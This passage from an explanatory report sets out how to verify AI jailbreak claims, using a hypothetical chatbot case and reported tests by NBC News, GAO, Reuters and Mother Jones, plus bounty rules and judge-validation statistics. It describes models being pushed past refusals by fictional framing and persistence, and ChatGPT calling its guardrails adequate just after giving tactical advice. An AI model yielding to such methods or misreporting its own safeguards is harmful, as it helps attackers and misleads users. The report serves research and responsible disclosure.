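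While waiting, the reporter can look for the original post and type the visible question into a new Corvid 4 chat. If Corvid 4 explains the Floating Lamp to anyone who asks, Brasskey may not have bypassed anything. If a share link arrives in time and names Corvid 4, the story can say that the model gave this answer at least once, under settings the reporter hasn't seen.

A live demonstration is most convincing when it runs on the reporter's own computer and account and uses a protected trick that the reporter picks after the session starts. Brasskey may want to paste the prompt while the reporter looks away, to protect the method. But the hidden text could contain the secret of the trick, so someone both sides trust should read it. Twenty tries with the prompt and 20 without it will then show whether the prompt works reliably.

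The second laboratory should have no ties to Brasskey or Halyard. It needs the prompt, the settings and the written rule for what counts as a success, but shouldn't see the reporter's results until it has its own. If the reporter gets 15 successes in 100 and the laboratory gets 2, journalists should give both figures and say that nobody has explained the gap. Even a week's work on one trick isn't enough evidence to call a jailbreak "universal".

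### Headlines and the evidence behind them

In August 2025, Gülen reported on Pliny's screenshots of the gpt-oss models under the headline "New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1", which presented the jailbreak as fact. "Jailbreaker says new OpenAI models are cracked" would have been just as short, and true whether or not the screenshots showed a real jailbreak. Schneier's June 2026 headline about Fable 5, "Jailbroken Within Days", also presented a claim as fact.

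SecurityWeek handled Pliny's Fable 5 claim more carefully. Its article said that Pliny "claimed" to have liberated the model and that the posted system prompt was "allegedly" real, and it included a detailed reply from Anthropic. The headline favoured the company a little because it led with Anthropic disputing a jailbreak that most readers had not yet heard of.

A headline can mislead even when its source is reliable. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four gave information that could help someone plan an attack, but only after investigators had worked around refusals and other safeguards. The commentator Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators' prewritten opening prompts failed on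 every platform.

The headline of CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* continued with "when asked to", which omits the platforms' refusals. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) named a government report as the source in its headline and stated that investigators had tested each platform only once.

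FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) also attributed the finding properly, but wrote that two platforms had suggested attacking the power grid with drones. GAO's own summary lists a drone for one platform and firearms for the other. Checking the original table would have caught this minor error.

Journalists should require a model's name with each percentage. The Next Web reported in 2026 that Cisco's researchers had tested 15 models for help with biological weapons, and that attack success rates "hit 88%", but that was the highest rate, and the lowest was 8%. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* covered a test, run with CNN's help, in which chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Claude discouraged violence in 76%, so the average describes neither chatbot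 well.

### Newsrooms that ran their own tests

The most thorough newsroom test of a jailbreak in this report is in NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025). Reporters used one jailbreak prompt with many harmful questions. The two gpt-oss models gave clear instructions in 243 of 250 tries, or 97.2%. The prompt also worked on o4-mini 93% of the time and on GPT-5-mini 49% of the time, but the article doesn't give the number of tries for either. GPT-5 refused in all 20 tries.

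NBC News wrote that GPT-5 "doesn't appear to be susceptible", which is about the strongest claim that 20 refusals can support. It also explained that ChatGPT switched users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini once they reached a message limit. Readers told only that "ChatGPT" had passed or failed would not have known that the result could change after the tenth message.

The expert review was narrower than the headline. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten answers about biological weapons from gpt-oss-120b, a model that people download rather than use in ChatGPT. Many individual steps looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. NBC News deserves credit for printing a finding that made its story less alarming. The article would have been stronger if it had also said how many of the hundreds of other answers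 an expert had read.

In January 2026, after Grok's owner announced new limits, nine Reuters reporters tested whether the chatbot would still turn ordinary photos of people into sexualised images. They used pictures of themselves and one another, so the test produced no images of strangers. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases, and in 29 of 43 about two weeks later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

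The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of an improvement, because a difference that large would turn up by chance at least one time in ten if nothing had changed. xAI didn't say whether it had changed anything between the two batches.

Reuters' headline *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) might lead a reader to guess that Grok complied one time in ten, while the Irish Examiner's version, which dropped "at times", might lead a reader to think it always complied. "In 74 of 98 tries" would have fitted the evidence better than either. Calling this a jailbreak would also be a mistake, because the reporters mostly just asked, and often told Grok that the person in the photo hadn't consented.

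Mother Jones (2026) reports a smaller test. In April, a reporter who has covered mass shootings for 14 years posed to ChatGPT as someone planning one. Its safeguards held in the first conversation. About a minute later, the reporter opened a new account, tried again, and got tactical advice for much of a roughly 20-minute conversation. An expert in assessing threats of violence read the full record and called the results "very disturbing".

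Two conversations are too few to estimate a success rate, and Mother Jones didn't offer one. It did report that the first try failed, which many claimants would have left out. The article names the voice the reporter picked for ChatGPT but not the model, so anyone trying to repeat the test doesn't know an important setting.

| Test | Amount of testing | Result | Who checked the content | What the publisher withheld |
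|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | 250 tries on two open-weight models, 20 on GPT-5, unstated numbers on two others | 97.2%, 0%, and 93% and 49% | A biotechnology researcher, for ten answers | The jailbreak prompt |
| Reuters | 98 requests to Grok in two batches | 82%, then 67% | The reporters, who could see the images | Little, as the article quotes several requests |
| Mother Jones | Two conversations with ChatGPT | One stalled, one gave advice | An anonymous threat assessment expert | Little, as the article prints long excerpts |
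| GAO | One test on each of four platforms | All four gave usable information | A bomb squad commander and an electricity industry specialist, among others | The prompts, the instructions and which platform gave which answer |

### Sentences for four levels of evidence

The wording should change as the evidence improves. These examples follow Brasskey's claim over about a week.

| Evidence | Possible headline | Sentences for the story |
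|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | User claims to have beaten new chatbot's safeguards | "An X user posted screenshots that we could not verify. They appear to show Corvid 4 explaining a protected magic trick. Halyard had not replied by 4 p.m." |
| One authentic conversation | Chatbot gave away protected trick at least once | "Corvid 4 explained the trick in a conversation that we opened on Halyard's website. We do not know how often this happens or whether the explanation is correct." |
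| A demonstration and a small rerun | Chatbot gave away protected trick in 3 of 20 tests | "In new chats on our own account, Brasskey's prompt got an explanation in 3 of 20 tries. The plain question got one in 0 of 20." |
| A measured rate | Prompt beats chatbot's safeguards about one time in seven | "We sent the prompt to Corvid 4 100 times between June 15 and 19, and it explained the trick 15 times. A magician who read all 15 answers said 11 would work." |

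"Could not verify" implies that the reporter tried. If nobody had time to try, "have not verified" is more honest. A story should also avoid calling Brasskey "researchers" or "experts", since Brasskey is one anonymous account with three screenshots.

### Why "jailbroken", "hacked" and "leaked" mislead

"Jailbroken" sounds like a lasting condition. A jailbroken phone stays that way because its owner has changed its software. Brasskey's prompt changes nothing for other users of Corvid 4, and it may not work for Brasskey the next time. "A user got Corvid 4 to explain a protected trick" is longer but describes what happened.

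"Hacked" suggests that someone broke into a computer or stole data. GZERO Media's 2024 article *An explosive ChatGPT hack* uses it for Amadon, who got bomb-making information by typing messages that set up a fictional game. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone broke into OpenAI's systems, but a ChatGPT customer who saw the headline could reasonably have worried about their password. The phrase "got around the safeguards" avoids that confusion.

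"Leaked" suggests that the text is a real document that came from inside the company. Until someone has compared the text with an original, a reporter can write that Brasskey posted "what it says are Corvid 4's instructions".

### What to ask when the developer denies it

A developer's denial needs checking in the same way as the original claim. When Halyard says that the screenshots "do not show a jailbreak", the reporter can reply with a few specific questions:

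- Which of the posted outputs did you examine, and which do you dispute?
- Did you find the original conversation in your logs, or did you try the prompt again? If you tried it again, on what date and how many times?
- Which model do the logs name for each answer?
- Did the answer break your rules as they stood on the day?
- May an outsider see the records, in confidence if necessary?

If Halyard answers none of these questions, the story should say so beside the denial. "Halyard said Corvid 4 did not write the steps but declined to say how it had checked" lets readers judge the denial. Silence isn't an admission, especially if the reporter gave Halyard only 40 minutes to respond on a Friday.

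A company can respond to a jailbreak claim with accurate numbers that don't address the claim. Brinsa describes a letter in which OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy expectations. But GAO had asked whether the whole exchange left the investigator with a workable plan, and one bad answer can be enough for that. A reporter should ask to see the three responses, and ask whether "current" policy means the policy at the time of the test.

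Many company replies don't deny any specific finding. When NBC News presented its findings, OpenAI answered that requests for help with mass harm violate its usage policies, which is true but doesn't explain why the models complied. xAI repeatedly sent Reuters the words "Legacy Media Lies" without identifying any false statement. OpenAI told Mother Jones that it had "already strengthened" its safeguards but wouldn't answer questions about the test, including whether its automated system had flagged the account. When a company says it has improved the product, the reporter should ask for the date of the change and, if there is time, run a second batch of tries.

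Asking the chatbot itself is also pointless. ChatGPT replied "Yes, absolutely" when the Mother Jones reporter asked whether its guardrails were adequate, shortly after it had given the tactical advice.

### What to leave out

A journalist can show that a safeguard failed without giving readers the means to repeat the failure. NBC News withheld its prompt because OpenAI seemed not to have fixed the problem in several models. GAO went further and hid which platform gave which answer. That made the report safer, but customers couldn't tell how each product had behaved. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. Newsrooms usually strike a better balance by naming the model and withholding the prompt, because an attacker learns much less from a model's name than from a working prompt.

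Mother Jones made the opposite choice and printed many of the questions and answers. Its reporter considered whether this might help an attacker, and decided that exposing the risk mattered more because anyone could already do the same thing. The argument has some force, since the test relied on persistence rather than a secret technique, but it is a weaker reason to print ChatGPT's advice than to print the questions. The expert's verdict and a few of ChatGPT's encouraging remarks would have shown the risk while giving an attacker less help.

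For a dangerous output, a reporter normally needs to give only the general subject, how complete an expert found the answer, and the success rate. A general label, such as "a fictional scenario", is enough to describe the technique. The reporter should leave out the wording, the order of the messages and the errors the expert found, since an attacker could use a list of errors to correct the answer. A link to Brasskey's post can still lead readers to the prompt if it is in the replies. Software can sometimes recover blurred text from a screenshot, so a solid black box in a newly saved image is safer.

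The newsroom should let an outside expert inspect the complete record if someone disputes the story. It should also tell the developer about a dangerous flaw before publishing.

### Whether to publish early or wait

The public has good reason to hear about failures quickly, because people are using the product now. Developers have little incentive to announce their own faults, so a newsroom that waits for the developer to admit a problem may wait a long time. NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI after the company called for vulnerability reports in August 2025, and several models still seemed vulnerable when the story appeared on October 10.

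Waiting can also make a finding out of date. GAO ran its tests in April 2026 and released the report on November 18. By then all four companies said they had improved their products, and the report didn't show whether the same methods still worked. A shorter report in May would have been more useful to anyone choosing a chatbot that month.

Journalists have the strongest reason to wait when screenshots are the only evidence. A false story about Corvid 4 would reach many people who never see the correction, and would give Brasskey an audience that Brasskey's own account might never have reached, as happened with the forged bot message of 2024. A true story carries a different risk, because people with bad intentions would learn from it that a working method exists and that they should hurry before Halyard fixes it.

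The harm from delaying a report depends on what readers could do with the news. If Corvid 4 may be exposing customers' private messages, customers can stop using it today, so an attributed report of a credible claim is worth publishing within the hour. If it may have explained a magic trick, readers don't need to act urgently, and the newsroom can spend a day on a demonstration and lose little except being first. When the possible harm is severe, the reporter can report the failure early and withhold the details until Halyard has had time to fix it.

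A newsroom that publishes early also has to update its story when new evidence comes in. If Halyard's logs show on Thursday that Corvid Mini wrote the four steps, the reporter should change Monday's headline and explain the change at the top of the article, so that readers who follow an old link will see it.

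## What developers and researchers should require before accepting a jailbreak

Halyard and outside researchers need stronger evidence before accepting a jailbreak claim than a reporter on deadline, who can attribute the claim to Brasskey and correct the story later. Halyard has to decide whether to change Corvid 4 for all its users, and researchers who cite the claim will build other work on it. But Halyard should start investigating on very little evidence, because only it can look up the conversation.

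### From the inbox to the fix

If Brasskey sends Halyard the screenshots, the staff could handle the report like this:

1. Receive it. They confirm that it has arrived and ask which model and app Brasskey used, when, and whether the method is already public. They also copy the relevant logs before the normal deletion date.
2. Find the session. They compare the logged conversation with the screenshot and note which model answered and whether a classifier stepped in.
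3. Reproduce it. They run the exact prompt many times on the version of Corvid 4 that was live that day, then on the current one.
4. Test variants and other models. They reword the prompt, try it on other protected tricks, and put the plain question to Corvid Mini and to competitors' models.
5. Rate it, once a magician has read the answers.
6. Fix it. They rerun the prompt and its variants, along with a large batch of harmless questions, to see how many of those the fix blocks by mistake.
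7. Reply. They tell Brasskey what they found, how many tries they made, on which version, and what they changed.

Many forms for reporting faults in AI don't ask for details that developers need. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Developers said they need to know the model's version, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's location, because laws differ between places. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. People who receive reports also said it was critical to know whether the reporter had gone public or was about to, but only Google and the security coordination center CERT asked.

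Anthropic's security bounty on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws, makes a tester's traffic easy to find. Its May 2026 rules require testers to register with a HackerOne email address and attach their username to every request. The bounty covers a different kind of fault, but if Halyard did the same for jailbreaks, its logs would also show the failures that Brasskey didn't post. If Brasskey sent the prompt 200 times from a tagged account and it worked four times, Halyard could count all 200 attempts without relying on Brasskey's memory.

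The staff should also check what the account was allowed to do. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on some of its models for approved security workers through its Cyber Verification Program, and independent researchers can apply for one of the three tiers. An answer from such an account may be permitted, and it doesn't show what an ordinary user would get.

Testing variants matters because a fix can be too specific. If Halyard trains its classifier on Brasskey's exact words, someone may get past it by changing a sentence. Anthropic's 99% figure for its June fix doesn't rule this out.

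After that episode, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. It also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards so that officials could test them independently. For security flaws, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to tell the researcher if it confirms a vulnerability. People who report jailbreaks should get at least that, because someone who hears nothing for two weeks has a fairly good reason to post on X.

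### A standard report form

Longpre and colleagues also built a reporting form, FLARE-AI. It develops ideas from *In-house evaluation is not enough*, a 2025 paper by some of the same people, and accepts reports of any behaviour that breaks a stated or implied policy. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities.

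Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. Sending it widely would help when a jailbreak affects many companies' models, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

The compulsory part is short as a compromise between security researchers, who said that long forms would put people off, and companies, which wanted more detail. For jailbreaks it leaves out too much, because the session identifier, the steps to reproduce the result and the statistics are all optional. Brasskey could submit a valid report that gave Halyard no quick way to find the conversation. A company that adopts the form should at least ask for the identifier or the time of the exchange. It is too early to say whether the form gets more flaws reported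 or fixed, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### What the bounties count as success

Bounty rules are useful outside bounty programs because a company that pays for jailbreaks has to write down what it will accept as one. Most of the bounty money is for universal jailbreaks that extract biological information.

Anyone can report such a jailbreak through the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted applicants free access to a copy of the newest model with its live classifiers. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for GPT-5.5 into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) has the clearest definition of success, which required a single prompt to get answers to five questions.

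| Programme | What it accepts | What counts as success | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public form | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | A technique that consistently works across several harmful questions | None stated |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | The same, against its classifiers | Detailed, accurate answers to a set list of questions, which Anthropic grades | $35,000 |
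| Anthropic's cyber programme, from mid-2026 | Possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anthropic reviews each submission | None stated in the announcement |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks in one product, Codex Desktop | One prompt answers all five questions, from a clean chat, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI's continuing bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and later models | The method defeats a challenge fixed in advance | $50,000 |

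OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.5 combines several of the earlier checks in one sentence. The clean chat rules out help from earlier messages, the prompt has to get past the model's refusal without triggering moderation, and the set questions prevent the claimant from picking the ones that happened to work. Halyard could copy the rule almost word for word, replacing the questions with five protected tricks.

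This rule is demanding, because a prompt that gets each answer 90% of the time, independently, will get all five in a single pass only 59% of the time. The rule is much easier to satisfy if entrants can start again as often as they like, so a company should state how many passes it allows.

A set list also lets someone who knows the five questions tune a prompt until it works on them, though the prompt may then fail on a sixth. Halyard could give Brasskey five tricks to work on and keep another five secret for the final test.

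Even a careful definition leaves borderline cases. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an earlier contest with eight levels and 339 participants. Four teams passed every level. One used a single universal jailbreak, two used several separate jailbreaks, and one used a method HackerOne calls "borderline-universal". All four could truthfully have posted that they beat every level, but only one had clearly found the universal jailbreak required for the largest prize.

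There are fewer places to report narrow jailbreaks. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that excludes jailbreaks, and gave rude language and easily searchable information as examples of what it wouldn't pay for. Anthropic's security bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but gives an email address for reporting them. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion over where to send reports is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

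The OpenAI programme does cover prompt injection, in which an outsider's text, for example on a web page, hijacks a user's AI agent. It requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. That threshold is reasonable when the attacker may get only one chance at each victim, but it would be a poor rule for jailbreaks, where the attacker is usually the user and can try again. Brasskey's prompt would fail the 50% rule because it works 15% of the time, yet ten tries would have about an 80% chance of at least one success.

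### Different decisions need different evidence

Halyard should require more proof for actions with larger consequences. Looking up a conversation takes a few minutes, but taking Corvid 4 offline would affect every customer.

| Decision | Evidence that should be enough | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the conversation | One output, with the time and the account or session | A few minutes of staff time |
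| Investigate fully | A match in the logs, or a credible report of a severe harm | Days of work |
| Add a temporary block | A successful rerun, or one authentic output that is dangerous by itself | Harmless requests blocked for a while |
| Pay a bounty | Success under the published rules, reproduced by staff | Money, and encouragement for weak reports |
| Announce that the jailbreak is real | An authentic answer from the named model, a count of the tries, and the rule it broke | Public confusion, and a hint to attackers |
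| Withdraw the model | A serious capability gain, and no quicker measure that would contain it | Everyone loses the service |

Halyard can keep the bar for an initial lookup low even if most reports are worthless, because the lookup lets it safely ignore most of them. If Halyard gets 200 reports a week and each lookup takes ten minutes, one person can check them all in about 33 hours. Investigating each one for three days would take 600 working days.

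Anthropic doesn't pay a security bounty for a report that lacks the detail staff need to reproduce the flaw. That is a fair condition for payment, but it would be too strict for opening a jailbreak report at all. A prompt that works once in a thousand tries may never work for the staff, even though the original success is still in the logs. However, confirming one output in the logs isn't enough to justify a payment or a press release.

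Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. If confirmation is slow, people can keep using the jailbreak in the meantime. When a report describes something like an attack on a power grid, and the conversation is clearly in the logs, it is probably better to block the method for a day while an expert reads the output, since a temporary block is easy to remove.

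There are other options between a temporary block and withdrawal. CNAS lists patching the particular jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, restricting access to users with verified identities and, as the strongest measure, cutting off public access. A government or company that withdraws a model should be able to explain why milder measures wouldn't have been enough. The June export-control order came with no such public explanation.

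### What researchers should report

A paper or a serious blog post about a jailbreak is citable if a stranger could tell what the researchers did and where the number came from. It should include:

- The exact model, the app or API, and the first and last day of testing. "Corvid 4, June" is too vague if Halyard changed the classifier on June 12.
- The settings, including the system prompt and whether fallback was on. Fang and colleagues mention that some jailbreak papers omit how the model chose its words, how the program retried, how it formatted messages, or what software it ran on.
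- Every attempt, including those the researchers spent on finding the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues add that two attacks with the same number of answers may have needed very different amounts of work, since some use extra AI models to write or select prompts.
- The rule for what counts as a success, written before the test.
- Evidence that the judge is accurate on this kind of answer.
- A control in which the same model gets the same requests without the jailbreak.
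- A way for vetted reviewers to see the prompts and the full answers.

Judge validation is the easiest requirement to fudge, because researchers can cite someone else's. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the accuracy checks on the original StrongREJECT judge don't apply when a different model follows the same instructions. They also recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that picks one answer from many.

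To validate a judge, the researchers take a random sample of answers, including some that the judge rejected, and have people label them. The labels give two numbers: s, the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f, the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate per attempt is p, the judge will report a rate of

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

which rearranges to

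p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a judge reports that 10% of attempts succeeded, and it catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, the estimated true rate is about 5.9%. If it had reported 5%, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone could produce that many flags. The 90% and 5% rates are themselves estimated from a labelled sample, so any error in them carries over to the corrected rate.

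The control can change the interpretation of a result just as much. On Vicuna, one of the models Nguyen and colleagues tested, an attack that put worked examples before the request succeeded on 22 of 50 requests according to the rubric judge, while the plain requests succeeded on 12 of 50. A headline rate of 44% would be accurate, but more than half of those successes may have had nothing to do with the attack.

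Researchers often can't publish everything, and they don't have to. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) publishes the test procedure, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what is missing. It makes the full transcripts available in confidence to peer reviewers and to the affected companies, which need them to fix the problem and test the fix.

That is a good example to follow, except that the key showing which results belong to which company's model is in the restricted set. Ordinary readers therefore can't check whether a particular model had the fault, and other researchers can't cite the result as evidence about any product.

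### When the claimant keeps the method secret

On July 24, 2026, Pliny claimed to have a technique that works on all models, but withheld the method. No independent test seems to be public, and no developer appears to have confirmed or refuted the claim. Pliny's reputation as a jailbreaker makes it plausible that some technique exists, but it is much weaker evidence that the technique works on all models, because an attack that always works on one model can fail completely on another.

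Keeping a jailbreak secret can lower its official severity. Anthropic's draft scale gives a technique that is already public the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. Publishing the method therefore makes the jailbreak more dangerous and raises its rating. Developers shouldn't treat a withheld method as a sign of bluffing when confidentiality can lower the severity score on their own scale.

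The claimant can still offer evidence in three main ways.

| What the claimant does | What it proves, and to whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the developer privately | The developer learns whether the method works on its models | Outsiders have only the developer's word, and other companies may hear nothing |
| Lets a trusted third party test it | Anyone who trusts the tester learns that it worked on those models and requests, on that date | Other models, other requests, and later versions |
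| Publishes a hash of the transcript | Once the transcript is out, anyone can check that the claimant had that exact text by that date | Whether a model wrote it, and whether the method works |

The hash is the weakest evidence, though people may find it the most impressive. Brasskey could write a fake conversation with Corvid 4, publish its hash, and reveal the text a month later, and the hashes would match. A claimant could also publish hashes of ten transcripts from ten accounts and later reveal only the one that turned out to look right. The hash is still worth having, partly because it stops Brasskey from copying a method that someone else publishes before the reveal.

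A third-party test can provide much stronger evidence if the tester chooses the conditions. For an "all models" claim, the tester should pick the models and requests after the claimant has finalized the method. Testing five models would be a reasonable start but not conclusive, because a technique that fails on one in five models would still work on all five randomly chosen models about a third of the time. A single clear failure would refute "all", though the technique could still be remarkable.

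As in a live demonstration for a reporter, someone other than the claimant has to read the prompts, in case the prompts contain the secret the model appears to reveal. Choosing the task at the last moment makes cheating harder, but a quick claimant could still type the answer into the prompt. The tester can promise to keep the prompts confidential and can store them in encrypted form in case of a dispute.

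If Brasskey tells Halyard about the jailbreak before the third party tests it, Halyard may fix the fault and the public evidence will be lost, but waiting for the test leaves users exposed. The test can come first if the jailbreak only reveals something harmless, like how a magic trick works. When the output is dangerous, Brasskey should tell Halyard at once and ask it to keep a copy of the old version for the tester. Preferably, Brasskey will have already published a hash of the prompt.

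### Who has to prove what

Claimants can make a strong case that developers should carry the burden of proof. A developer has the logs, knows which model answered, and can run the old version of the system. It can also close the account of anyone who tests too much. Bounty rules give it further control. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks deserve a reward at its "sole criteria and discretion", and participants must sign an agreement not to disclose any jailbreak without its consent, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement for its bio bounty. A person who has proved a jailbreak to either company may therefore be unable to prove it to anyone else.

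Legal protection for testers is patchy. Anthropic promises in its security bounty not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but it judges good faith itself, and the bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks. A promise not to sue also doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues call safe harbour protections, which shield good-faith researchers from such consequences, essential.

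Developers also have reason to ask for evidence. Anyone can post "Corvid 4 is wide open" in a minute, and disproving it could take Halyard's staff a week. AI makes this worse because it can write convincing reports of faults that don't exist. Anthropic says it may close false or theoretical reports written by AI, and it requires security researchers to provide a working demonstration. Some researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted also worried that near-identical reports could flood a shared system. Officials may also act on an unproven claim, as they did against Fable 5 in June while Anthropic was still disputing how serious the finding was.

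The burden of proof should be divided according to who made each assertion and who holds the record that would settle it. Brasskey made the claim, so it should give Halyard enough detail to find the conversation and back up any statement about how often the prompt works or how many tricks it unlocks. Once Halyard has those details, "we have seen no proof" is no longer a reasonable reply, because only Halyard can check the logs. If Halyard answers that the steps came from Corvid Mini, or that they are in every beginner's book, it should support those claims too.

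The same approach applies when either side withholds information. If Brasskey won't give even the time of the conversation, Halyard can set the claim aside without calling it false. If Brasskey provides the time, the account and permission to read the chat, but Halyard still won't say what its logs contain, outsiders can fairly give Halyard's denial very little weight.

### Who could settle a dispute

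A good adjudicator would need access to the logs, the skill to rerun an attack, and the freedom to publish a conclusion that one side dislikes. No existing body clearly has all three for public jailbreak claims.

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have the necessary skill. But the US center is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. If the center had judged Fable 5's safeguards inadequate, companies might have suspected it of defending its own department.

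CNAS proposes a permanent process in which the center and the National Security Agency would test and rate each jailbreak, share the result across the government, and decide how to disclose it publicly. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. This would be a great improvement on a phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary. Its main weakness is that the agencies would control disclosure. An agency with an interest in using software flaws or restricting a model shouldn't be able to withhold a finding indefinitely. A deadline for publication, with only the dangerous details removed, would reduce the problem.

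The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in late 2026 may be better placed to check a single conversation, because they already work with the companies. But access to study a model doesn't automatically include permission to read a customer's chats or publish a ruling on a public dispute. The companies would have to add both permissions to the agreements, which they could do fairly easily for cases where the claimant consents.

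A company can also ask an expert it chooses, as Anthropic did with Katie Moussouris. The verdict would be more credible if the claimant had to approve the expert, or if each side named one.

An event at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 is a small precedent for a neutral panel. Longpre and colleagues describe how participants first received a written description of what a model was supposed to do, then submitted reports with statistical evidence, while an independent panel handled disputes. Halyard and Brasskey could use the same arrangement, since most of their argument is about what Corvid 4 was meant to withhold and how often it failed to. But a conference lasts only a few days, and a permanent panel would need funding that didn't come entirely from the companies it judged.

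A claimant with a secret method could also demonstrate it in a contest, on tasks that someone else has set. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading developers' models. A win would show that the method works in the contest, but not that last month's screenshots were genuine or that the method works on the public version of the model.

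### The minimum evidence for each claim

The table gives the least evidence that should persuade a careful outsider. It applies to developers' replies as well as to claimants' posts.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "The chatbot wrote this" | A share link, a matching provider log, or a live demonstration on someone else's computer |
| "This particular model wrote it" | The provider's record naming the model for the whole answer |
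| "I got past the model's refusal" | The plain request refused and the jailbreak answered, under the same settings, in enough tries to rule out luck |
| "I got past the safety classifier" | A record showing no block or fallback, on a subject that the classifier covers, and a rule saying it should have blocked the answer |
| "It works reliably" | A number of tries fixed in advance, with every failure counted |
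| "It is a universal jailbreak" | One unchanged method, tested on requests from across the whole class that someone else chose |
| "It works on all models" | The same test on models from several developers, chosen by the tester |
| "My secret method works" | A test by a third party who can read the prompts in confidence |
| "It gives dangerous help" | An expert's verdict on the full answer, and a comparison with search engines and weaker models |
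| "This is the leaked system prompt" | A match with the original, or for a provisional claim, identical text from several independent extractions |
| Developer: "The screenshot is fake" | A log search that covers the right account and time, which an outsider can inspect |
| Developer: "Another model wrote it" | The record for each disputed answer |
| Developer: "We could not reproduce it" | The date, the version, the settings and the number of tries |
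| Developer: "The information is public" | A named source, or the same answer from weaker models that had no extra hints |
| Developer: "We have fixed it" | Reruns of the original prompt and of reworded versions, with the number of tries and the share of harmless requests now blocked |
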